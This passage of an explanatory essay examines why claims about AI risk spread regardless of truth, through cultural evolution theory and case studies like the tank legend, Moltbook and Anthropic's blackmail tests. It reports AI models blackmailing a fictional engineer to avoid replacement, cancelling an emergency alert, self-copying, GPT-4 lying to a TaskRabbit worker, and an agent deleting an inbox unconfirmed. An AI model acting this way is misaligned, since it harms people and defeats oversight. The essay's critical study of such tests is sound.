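# Why some claims about AI risk and AI behavior spread whether or not they are true

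## What it means for a claim to spread for reasons other than truth

Most people learn about artificial intelligence (AI) from news stories, posts and colleagues, and only rarely test a system themselves or read a technical paper. Many of the claims that reach them this way are accurate. But a claim can also spread because it frightens or surprises people, because it makes one side of an argument look good, or because somebody famous repeated it, and these reasons have little to do with whether it is true. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists have studied this kind of spread for decades, mostly in folktales, rumors and technologies, and their concepts apply to claims about AI with little adjustment.

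Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) and Georgia Tech built chatbots that bargained with one another over books, hats and balls. In 2017, news stories reported that the bots had invented their own language and that Facebook had shut them down out of fear. The first claim was roughly true. The training didn't reward the bots for sticking to English, and they drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "three for me, the rest for you". The second claim was false. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explains that the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with humans, so they adjusted the settings and carried on. Many of the same articles included both claims, so they spread about equally well, and a reader could not have judged which was true by how often each appeared.

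### How ideas vary and spread

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas and practices change in frequency and form as people learn them from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), researchers typically follow Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd in defining culture as any information that can affect behavior and that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Social learning is any learning that other people influence, including reading a headline or half-hearing a colleague.

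The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* describes ideas as evolving when versions of them differ, people learn those versions socially, and some versions spread better than others. The chatbot story meets all three conditions. In one version the bots drifted into shorthand, in another they invented a language, and in a third they invented a language and their makers panicked. Readers picked up one version or another and repeated it, and some versions were repeated more than others. In this last step, called selective retention, a version can win because it is correct or because it fits in a headline.

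The comparison with genes has limits. People get their genes from two parents but their ideas from teachers, friends, books and the internet. Mesoudi (2024) notes in *Cultural Evolution* that learning from peers makes culture change faster than learning from parents does.

A transmission bias is any tendency to notice, remember, believe or pass on some ideas more than others. As Mesoudi points out, "bias" here has its statistical sense of "not random". It doesn't imply error, so a habit of passing on only what one has checked would also be a transmission bias. Content biases depend on what the idea says, for example that it warns of danger. Context biases depend on who holds the idea or how many people do. They include prestige bias, the tendency to copy people or institutions of high standing, and conformist bias, the tendency to copy what most others appear to believe.

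These biases can act at different stages of transmission. *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, a study of urban legends by Eriksson and Coultas, splits transmission into three phases, and Stubbersfield's *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (2022) sorts the existing experiments by phase. In the choose-to-receive phase, a person decides what to attend to, such as which headline to click. In the encode-and-retrieve phase, the person stores the content in memory and later recalls it, usually losing some of it. In the choose-to-transmit phase, the person decides whether to pass it on.

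A feature that helps a claim in one phase of its spread may not help it in another. *The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) describes a study of the BBC's website in which people most often read about accidents and disasters but most often shared stories about social welfare and about science and technology. Across categories, reading and sharing were slightly negatively correlated. Experiments on threatening content likewise find clearer effects on attention and memory than on sharing. Acerbi's list of people's aims in sharing includes reputation, loyalty to a group and simply joining in, and accuracy is only one way to earn a reputation. Because forwarding a link requires no memory, Stubbersfield expects the choice to transmit to matter more online than it did in spoken storytelling, though how much more is an open question.

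### Selection and attraction

Researchers in the field all accept that people both copy ideas and alter them, but they disagree about whether copying or altering does more to explain which ideas survive.

Boyd and Richerson, and later Joseph Henrich, built their models mainly around selection, in which people copy more or less faithfully and culture changes because some versions get copied more often. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates this with baby names. Parents pick a name already in use and leave it unchanged, which makes it slightly more common.

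The anthropologist Dan Sperber observes that people seldom copy a story exactly when they retell it. Nobody repeats Cinderella word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive because each teller rebuilds the story and the memorable parts keep coming back. Cultural attraction is this tendency of retellings to drift toward the same few forms because people reconstruct stories in similar ways. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, add that a tradition can look stable even if every retelling changes it, provided the changes lean in the same direction. An attractor is a form that retellings drift toward, whether or not people find it appealing, and it can result from physical or practical constraints as well as from psychology.

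Selection and attraction predict different patterns in how people retell a claim. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model lied in 5% of the trials of an artificial test. If the claim spreads through selection, someone must first write an exaggerated version. That version then circulates alongside the accurate one, each mostly intact, and makes up a growing share of the retellings. If the claim spreads through attraction, the process can start from the accurate version alone. People who have never seen one another's posts each drop the percentage and the word "test", and their versions converge on "AI lies to its makers" without anyone planning it.

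Experiments have shown both selection and attraction. In a transmission chain, each participant retells a text to the next, so researchers can measure what drops out and what changes. Eriksson and Coultas ran urban legends through such chains and found that disgusting details outlasted milder ones. When they let participants choose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, participants again favored the disgusting ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that selection seems to have had the larger effect, since the mild material disappeared entirely when people could choose but partly survived when they could only retell. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) reviews a purer case of attraction, from research on bloodletting. Participants retold descriptions of accidental cuts, and some of these turned into stories about bloodletting as a treatment.

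Digital copying does not quite settle the matter in favor of selection, because people sometimes change a text before passing it on, even though copy and paste makes no errors. Acerbi reports a study of Facebook posts from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste a text to share it. One message about health care appeared in exactly the same form more than 470,000 times. But across the texts in the study, about 11 copies in 100 differed from the original, and many of the changes were deliberate jokes or political reversals.

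Theory has not settled whether selection or attraction matters more, either. Henrich and Boyd argued from a mathematical model that when both are present, selection alone decides the outcome, however strong the attraction. Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on assuming that the version people prefer to copy sits exactly at an attractor and that nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without those assumptions, both forces matter. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing and say the balance should be measured case by case, which seems right.

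It is hard to measure why an alarming version of a story spread, because different processes can produce the same outcome. Mesoudi simulated people who each held a number between 0 and 100, starting near 10, which could stand for how alarming their version of a story is. The average climbed toward 100 when people sometimes copied whoever had the highest number, and also when they copied at random but tended to nudge the number upward. Copying the highest number raised the average faster in larger populations, which contain more versions to choose from, while nudging worked at the same pace in populations of any size.

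In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a site like Reddit where only AI agents may post, appeared to ask for private channels that humans could not read. News sites reported that machines were seeking a secret language, as they had with the chatbots in 2017. The cause was almost certainly different this time. The 2017 bots had learned a shorthand because it helped them bargain, whereas Kahn argues that the Moltbook agents were imitating human posts and science fiction. Attraction seems to explain why such different events produced nearly the same story. But reporters may also have reused the 2017 coverage, and the agents' training text probably included it.

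### Truth-insensitive spread

A claim's spread is truth-insensitive if the claim would have spread about as widely had it been false. Nobody can observe this directly, because it involves a comparison with something that didn't happen. In practice, one can look for whatever would have stopped the claim had it been false, such as readers who could check it or a sharer with a reputation to lose. For a claim that is in fact false, the comparison is with how widely it would have spread had it been true. For example, the false 2017 headlines about Facebook's researchers panicking would have looked much the same if the researchers really had panicked.

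A true claim can spread for reasons other than its truth. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, wrote on X that an AI agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had close to 10 million views by early March. The story was a little alarming, and it was funny at a safety researcher's expense. Few people who saw it could have checked it, and an invented version under Yue's name would presumably have spread about as far. That is not evidence that her account was false, because it only describes how the claim spread.

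Lying is also different, because it depends on what the teller believes. Kahn reports that one researcher looked into the three most viral Moltbook screenshots about private communication and linked two of them to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist. Someone who first shared the screenshots may well have meant to deceive. The many people who passed them on probably believed them, but their sincerity did not make the spread depend any more on whether the claims were true.

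A claim that spreads for reasons other than truth does not necessarily cause harm, even if it is false. While the false story about plotting machines was spreading, the security firm Wiz found a Moltbook database that exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys (the credentials programs use to access online services). A user whom the story scared away from Moltbook would have avoided that exposure.

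### How much going viral should change a belief

The effect of all this on what a reader should believe comes down to one ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a viral claim is true as P(viral | true) × P(true) / P(viral), where P(viral | true) is the chance that a true claim goes viral. The same rule gives the probability that a viral claim is false. Dividing one by the other cancels P(viral) and leaves the odds:

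odds(true | viral) = odds(true) × P(viral | true) / P(viral | false)

Take a pool of 1,000 claims of which 30% are true, so that the prior odds are 300 to 700.

| Share of true claims that go viral | Share of false claims that go viral | Viral and true | Viral and false | Chance that a viral claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 30 | 140 | about 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 60 | 70 | about 46% |

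If true and false claims are equally likely to go viral, going viral is no evidence either way, and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. The ratio between the two rates matters, not their size, so rates of 1% for true claims and 2% for false ones would give the same 18% as rates of 10% and 20%. The prior matters just as much, though people tend to forget it. If a claim was 90% likely to be true beforehand, and false claims of its kind go viral twice as often as true ones, it is still about 82% likely to be true after going viral. Someone who dismisses every viral claim is therefore ignoring the prior, as is someone who believes them all.

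A content bias that doesn't depend on truth can still make false claims more common among viral ones, because people who invent or embellish a claim are free to make it frightening, and people who report facts are not. Suppose that frightening claims go viral 20% of the time and dull ones 5% of the time, whether or not they are true, but that 60% of the false claims are frightening and only 20% of the true ones are. Out of the same 1,000 claims, 24 true ones and 98 false ones go viral, so the chance that a viral claim is true falls from 30% to about 20%. Yet a reader who already knows that a claim is frightening learns nothing more about its truth from its popularity, because 60 of the 480 frightening claims are true, or 12.5%, and the proportion is the same among those that go viral.

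Which way the ratio leans is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between settings. Acerbi, in *Digital media and cultural evolution* (2026), describes people as generally wary learners and thinks researchers and the media have overstated the threat of online misinformation. Wariness pushes the ratio above one where people can check claims. The risk to the person posting also varies, since an academic who posts a false result in front of colleagues risks much more embarrassment than a stranger who posts a screenshot of a scheming chatbot.

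### Why sensible habits can mislead a population

People who respond to frightening claims are often reasoning well. Suppose that heeding a warning takes an hour and that ignoring a true one means losing a thousand hours. Heeding a warning then saves time on average if it has more than one chance in a thousand of being true. A person who takes precautions against a danger that is 2% likely spends one hour to avoid an expected loss of twenty.

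When people pass on every warning they would heed, most of those warnings can be false. Of a hundred warnings that are each 2% likely to be true, about two are true, but the listener hears all hundred without the percentages. Reports that nothing happened do not circulate in the same way, so nothing offsets the warnings. According to research that Stubbersfield cites, listeners also believe information about hazards more readily than about benefits, especially if they already think the world is dangerous.

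Small biases in what people pass on also compound. If people at each step pass on the frightening version of a story 10% more often than the sober one, then after ten steps the frightening version has gained by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Mesoudi remarks that people are poor at predicting such population-level effects unaided, which is much of the reason for building formal models. Boyd and Richerson argue that social learning was beneficial overall in the environments where it evolved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not follow that everything people learn this way is good for them, or that the habit still benefits them in a modern information environment.

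Fear is only one case in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. An investor who loses little by trying a useless AI product, and gains a lot by finding a good one early, has reason to follow up claims that are probably false. If investors also repeat those claims to one another, they will come to overestimate what the products can do, in the same way that worried people come to overestimate the danger.

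## Finding where a claim began

Someone checking a popular claim can often learn more by finding out where it began than by reading more retellings. The first step is to write the claim as one sentence that somebody could check. "Neural networks learn the wrong thing" is too vague, because almost anything would fit it. A better version is "US Army researchers trained a neural network to detect tanks, and it learned to detect the weather instead." This version mentions a project, a failure and a cause, and the project could be real even if the failure is not.

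The next step is to collect versions of the claim and order them by publication date, regardless of when the events supposedly happened. The step after that is to list the details that differ between versions. The last step is to trace each version's citations back through earlier works until the citations stop.

A claim may trace back to a documented event, such as an experiment reported by the people who ran it, or to a real source that people have garbled. For example, a popular story holds that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. Gwern points out in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the organizers proposed two months of work by ten people, and hoped only for a significant advance on one or more problems. A claim may also begin as a hypothetical that others repeated as fact, or as an invention, like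 the viral screenshot of a Moltbook post that never existed. Often the earliest version anyone can find gives no source, which leaves the claim unverified but not necessarily false.

### The neural network that learned the weather

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its answers match the ones its trainers want. In the usual story, the army trains one to sort photographs with tanks from photographs without them. It sorts them perfectly, even ones it has not seen before, but fails on a new batch. Somebody then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather. People with quite different views of AI have told the story. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to argue that networks lack common sense, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, told it in 2008 while warning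 that it might not be true.

Gwern collected versions published between 1992 and 2017, including these:

| Year | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny days (tanks) from cloudy ones | The researchers took more pictures |
| 1998 | Trees with and without tanks behind them | Cloudy days (tanks) from sunny ones | The Pentagon ordered more pictures |
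| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glamorous photographs from blurry spy shots | Real tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clear days from overcast ones | It failed on a third set of pictures |
| 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine from gray winter steppe | A demonstration for the military failed |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
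| 2012 | An army range with and without tanks | Morning shadows from afternoon ones | It "found" a tank that was completely hidden |

Versions of the tank story differ even on the weather, with the tanks in sunshine in a 1992 version and under cloud in a 1998 one. Tellers also variously set the story in the early days of neural networks, in the 1980s and in the 1991 Gulf War. These disagreements don't prove that the story is false, since witnesses to real events also contradict one another. But tellers mostly agree on the tanks, the impressive score and the silly shortcut, and disagree on supporting details such as how anyone discovered the mistake, which is the pattern cultural attraction would produce. A stronger reason to doubt the story is that nobody names the researchers, and the few citations lead only to other retellings.

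Jeff Kaufman followed those citations in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). A commenter on a web forum had suggested, as a possible source, a 1993 report on data collection at Fort Carson, an army base. Kaufman ruled it out because Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already told the story in a 1992 article. They called it a "legend" there, but Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words, without "legend", in a book published the same year. Neither text gives a source. Gwern adds that the 1972 edition of the book doesn't contain the story, that a similar one appeared in a 1991 television documentary, and that one person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

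The most likely origin is an event that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which Gwern quotes. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so perhaps the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. The email doesn't mention anyone testing this idea.

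Gwern thinks the talk was about a project at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N.C. Randall, tried to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. But Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and his 1964 paper with Randall mentions no failure. They also seem to have processed the images in a way that removes overall brightness. If so, their network could hardly have made the mistake Fredkin suggested.

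Gwern concludes that the story is an urban legend, which grew when people repeated Fredkin's hypothetical question as if it were a finding. This is probably right, though Fredkin was recalling a remark from half a century before, and the story was so famous by then that it may have colored his memory. The link to Kanal and Randall is also Gwern's inference. Still, nobody has come forward in all that time to say they worked on the failed project, and Kaufman sees this as a reason to doubt the story, since so many people know it.

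Dataset bias, the failure that the story illustrates, is real. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a program to recognize 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The program did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. In a competition to identify fish from photographs, programs could predict the kind of fish from the boat where the picture was taken. Gwern considers such failures less common and less serious than the tank story implies, because image classifiers usually lose only some of their accuracy on new data. In a 2011 study, a car detector fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when researchers tested it on a different collection of pictures.

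Some examples used in place of the tank story also have problems. In one popular example, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

### Who started the viral posts on Moltbook

Researchers tracing the viral posts on Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026, have hundreds of thousands of posts with exact times but often can't tell who was behind them. Within days of the launch, people were sharing posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. The claim to check is that the agents did these things without a person telling them to.

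There were early reasons for doubt. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz, which had found the site's exposed database, also found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents there and that the site had no checks to distinguish real AI from simple scripts. In another Fortune (2026) story, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said the posts were probably a mixture that included human writing.

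Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by their posting rhythms. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, software with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent on a schedule. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who stepped in would disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

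If an agent posts five times, at intervals of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours, the average interval is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.4. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a coefficient of variation of 0.1. If the intervals are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 but the standard deviation is 6, so the coefficient is 1.5. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

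The site went offline because of the exposed database and reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used this outage as another test, expecting content that depended on human effort to become rarer afterward. For each of six viral phenomena, Li searched for the earliest post or comment with certain keywords, looked up the posting rhythm of the agent that posted it, and compared how common the topic was before and after the outage.

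| Phenomenon | First poster's rhythm | Decline after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 7.22-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
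| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

None of the six viral stories began with a clearly autonomous agent, and the four that Li attributes to people became 2.48 to 7.22 times rarer. Li concludes that the stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

### Testing the timing method

Li found no phenomenon that began with an autonomous agent, but could classify only four of the six first posters. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847^4). The result is therefore weak evidence that autonomous agents are less likely than others to start a viral topic.

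The declines are hard to interpret too. Li's rule labels a topic human-seeded if its first poster was irregular or if the topic became more than twice as rare, and the anti-human manifestos met only the second condition. Talk of "my human" fell more sharply than three of the four human-seeded topics, but Li attributes that drop to a disruption to the platform's own suggestions, which had encouraged agents to describe helping their humans. Changes to the platform could have reduced the other topics as well. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found six changes to Moltbook's instructions for agents in its first 40 days and attribute a surge of comments on February 4 to 6, just after the restart, to such changes. People and agents may also have moved on to other topics.

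The interruption was also less clean than the argument requires. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The paper also counts 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, when the site was down according to those times. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents came back first, because 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours were irregular. In another, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners returned. Li uses both statements to support the method. Since every agent needed its owner to log it back in, the order of return may mostly reflect which owners were paying attention.

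Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, because hardly anyone posts exactly on the half hour, day and night, for a week. But irregular posting is poor evidence of a human. An automated agent may run early because another agent mentioned it, wait because the site limits how often it can post, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports scheduling its own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes, but having to restart some sessions by hand when they hit such limits. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents were irregular, although many of them acted more than once a minute and one typically left 0.012 seconds between actions, so a plainly automated account can have a very uneven rhythm. Their numbers are not directly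 comparable with Li's, because they included comments and Li did not.

The first consciousness post seems to be a case of this. Li says it discusses error correction in several fields, and thinks it is more consistent with careful human writing. Lewis lists an early post on that subject by an agent called Dominus, probably the same one. On the night of January 28, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment, which no human typist could do.

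That still doesn't show that Dominus chose its topic. Owners write the files that give their agents a personality, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona whose owner decides what it believes and talks about. An owner could tell an agent to preach a new religion and then leave it alone, and its sermons would appear on a regular schedule. The reverse can also happen. An agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had just told it to post. If so, a person determined the timing and the agent determined the content. Posting rhythms can therefore help show whether a machine was running on a schedule, but the claim about Moltbook depends on who had the idea.

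Li's results also changed within a week. The February 7 version classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. It also found that other signs of human involvement, such as owners with no followers on X, became more common as posting became more irregular. Five days later, with more data and a revised method, the figures were 15.3% and 54.8%, and the other signs had no clear relationship to timing. Li acknowledges having no posts whose true authorship is known, and warns that errors may remain because the work was rushed.

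Other researchers assumed that Moltbook's users were all AI. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, state that no human users take part, and find that agents barely adapt to one another. If owners were steering the agents, their instructions could account for some of this. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, write that agents spontaneously developed governance and religion within days. Yet they also found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, and that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. Three of the four top-scoring posts they list came from the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li attributes these accounts and a fourth to a single human operator, because their comments on the same post typically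 came 12 seconds apart. Their writing was more varied than one would expect from one operator, so this attribution is also uncertain. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful, and limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, because the researchers had not checked that every account was non-human.

The posts themselves are mostly documented, but the evidence doesn't establish either that agents started the viral topics unprompted or that people started nearly all of them. Readers who found the first claim too exciting to be true should be equally careful with the second.

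### How tracing goes wrong

A circular citation occurs when works cite one another and none of them has independent evidence. Gwern and several others searched for the source of the tank story for more than five years and kept finding secondary sources that cited each other. Often, many works also depend on a single one. A book from 2000 repeats the story almost word for word from a 1994 chemistry paper, which took it from a television program, so the three count as one source at most. Careful writers can make the problem worse when they check their version against Dreyfus's and correct it to match. The versions then agree more closely, though nobody has learned anything new about what happened.

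Another mistake is to treat the earliest version found as the first. Kaufman originally reasoned that a real event would have happened only five to ten years before the 1992 article, so it was suspicious that people were already calling it a legend. In 2017 a reader pointed out Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper, and Kaufman withdrew the argument. A keyword search like Li's can miss an earlier post that uses different words. Even the first post may not have inspired the later ones, since agents built on similar models can arrive at the same topic independently.

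Credit also tends to go to whoever made an idea popular. Lewis found an example on Moltbook involving the *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine to decide whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. An agent called AI-Noon introduced the concept on January 29, and a much more active agent, eudaemon_0, popularized it as a way to check where software came from. Other agents used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. In 69% of these they mentioned neither agent. Overall, they mentioned eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon, so a reader who followed the credits would usually have reached the wrong agent.

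## Comparing the retelling with the original test

When a claim traces back to a real experiment, the next step is to find out what people left out as they repeated it. Tests of AI systems are easy to retell badly because the result is usually one vivid act, while the conditions take a page of dull description. Many of the best-known stories come from constructed tests, fictional situations that researchers build to see whether they can get a model to act badly. The meaning of a result from such a test depends mostly on the conditions.

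It helps to read the original first and list its conditions before going back to the retelling, since anyone who starts from the retelling tends to check only what is in it. The list should answer these questions:

- What did the researchers tell the model to do?
- What could the model do, and which options had the researchers closed off?
- How many times did they run the test, how often did the result occur, and what happened when they removed the pressure?
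- What did people do during the run?
- Which version of the model did they test?

The reader then marks which of the test's conditions appear in the article, in its headline and in posts about it. Each is marked separately because a headline can omit every condition that the article includes, and many people see only the headline. Not every omission matters. For example, leaving out an invented company's name doesn't change what people understand about the test, but leaving out that the company was invented does.

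### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report called a system card. The famous test takes up three short paragraphs. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. They removed other options because, when it had them, the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

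Under these conditions, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, though Anthropic gives no number for that version. People who quote 84% are therefore not picking the worst result. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of runs in this passage, so 84% could mean 21 runs out of 25 or 840 out of 1,000.

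Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is consistent with the 84% figure, which counts only runs of a scenario built to produce blackmail and doesn't measure how often the model would attempt it in ordinary use.

The table below compares four retellings with the card. The first is an article that Fortune (2025) published on May 23, and the second is the headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The third is the sentence about Claude in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a story by Urbain (2025) for the news agency AFP. The fourth is an imaginary post that reads "Claude blackmails people 84% of the time".

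| Condition | Fortune's article | Axios's headline | AFP's sentence | Imaginary post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planted emails | Yes | No | Only the threat and the affair | No |
| Instruction about long-term consequences | Yes | No | No | No |
| No ethical option left | Yes | No | No | No |
| How often it happened | "Most" scenarios | No | No | 84%, but of what? |

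The Axios headline isn't false, since a model that attempts blackmail in a test does show an ability to blackmail, and the article mentions that the emails were fictional. But someone who sees only the headline can't tell whether this happened in a test or in real use. The AFP sentence is worse, because it turns many staged runs into one event in which the model "lashed back" at an engineer. Even a headline has room to say that the behavior occurred in a test. Fortune ran the AFP story under a headline that ended with "during stress-testing scenarios", and Dawn ran the same story a day later without those words in the headline, as *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025).

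The retelling also changed who was threatened. In the test, the engineer worked for the invented company, and nobody at Anthropic received a threat. But in both AFP headlines, AI threatens "its creators", and Axios described the emails as being about the model's creators. Stories of machines that turn on their makers are much older than Claude, so this change may be a small case of cultural attraction, although the AFP reporter may have picked up the detail from Axios.

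PC Gamer's headline combined the 84% figure with a statement that Claude engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. That statement came from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, and concerned an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic thinks the early version did so badly largely because it was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault that later training mostly removed. The article's writer warned that the 84% figure "requires context" and supplied the emails and the instruction.

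### The later study with the 96% figure

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic misalignment*, which people often conflate with the first. It tested 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that day. In the version with the highest blackmail rates, the researchers also told the model that its main goal was to serve American interests, and the emails showed the company turning away from that goal. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick never did with that exact prompt.

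| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Goal the researchers assigned | The replacement model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | None mentioned | Shares the model's values | 84% |
| Later study, threat only | None | Has the same goals | 86% |
| Later study, threat and conflict | Serve American interests | Has opposite goals | 96% |
| Later study, control | None | No replacement planned | 0% |

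The version with a threat and no assigned goal is the closest to the system card's test, and the two rates are nearly the same. With 100 runs, chance alone could easily move a rate by several points. The 96% came from different instructions, so the increase from 84% in May to 96% in June doesn't show that the model had become more dangerous.

Anthropic itself made the two tests easy to confuse. In one post, it introduced the second test as the full story behind the first, and said that in the system card's experiment an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The system card's scenario involves an engineer instead of an executive and gives no time of day. The screenshots in the post come from a demonstration with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6.

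Small details help distinguish the tests. The engineer and the 84% figure come from the system card, while Kyle Johnson, the goal of serving American interests and the 96% figure come from the later study. The Next Web (2026) matched these details correctly and used the word "fictional" three times in one sentence. Western Sydney University's *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* gives a short, accurate retelling that includes the assigned goal, the fictional emails and the limited options. By contrast, Fortune (2025), reporting the study, and Fortune (2026), reporting Anthropic's announcement that it had fixed the behavior, both wrote that models had blackmailed "users". Kyle Johnson is a fictional character, so no user was blackmailed. Anthropic is partly responsible for the wording, because its own post says Opus 4 blackmailed "the user" in 96% of runs.

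The study's most extreme scenario had the executive trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and let the model cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled it in more than half of the runs. Salib (2025) kept the main qualification, that this was a simulation, by putting "In recent simulations" under the title *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The phrase "to Save Itself" is less well supported, because the researchers had also given the models a goal that the executive opposed, and this result can't separate self-preservation from pursuit of the goal.

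Critics sometimes compare a retelling with the wrong test. In July 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared this claim with an Apollo Research test in which the testers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. But Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The card reports a few instances of fictional self-copying, generally by a model that faced retraining for plainly harmful purposes. Hinton's version is closer to the Apollo test than to these instances, so he may have combined the two. Either way, the conditions of the Apollo test don't show what happened in the tests described in the card.

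### How GPT-4 deceived a gig worker

The original document on the Claude test included the test's conditions, but other people left them out when they retold it. In a famous story from 2023, the first published account already left out most of the conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* briefly summarizes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is one and invent an excuse, and replies that it has a vision impairment. The worker then helps.

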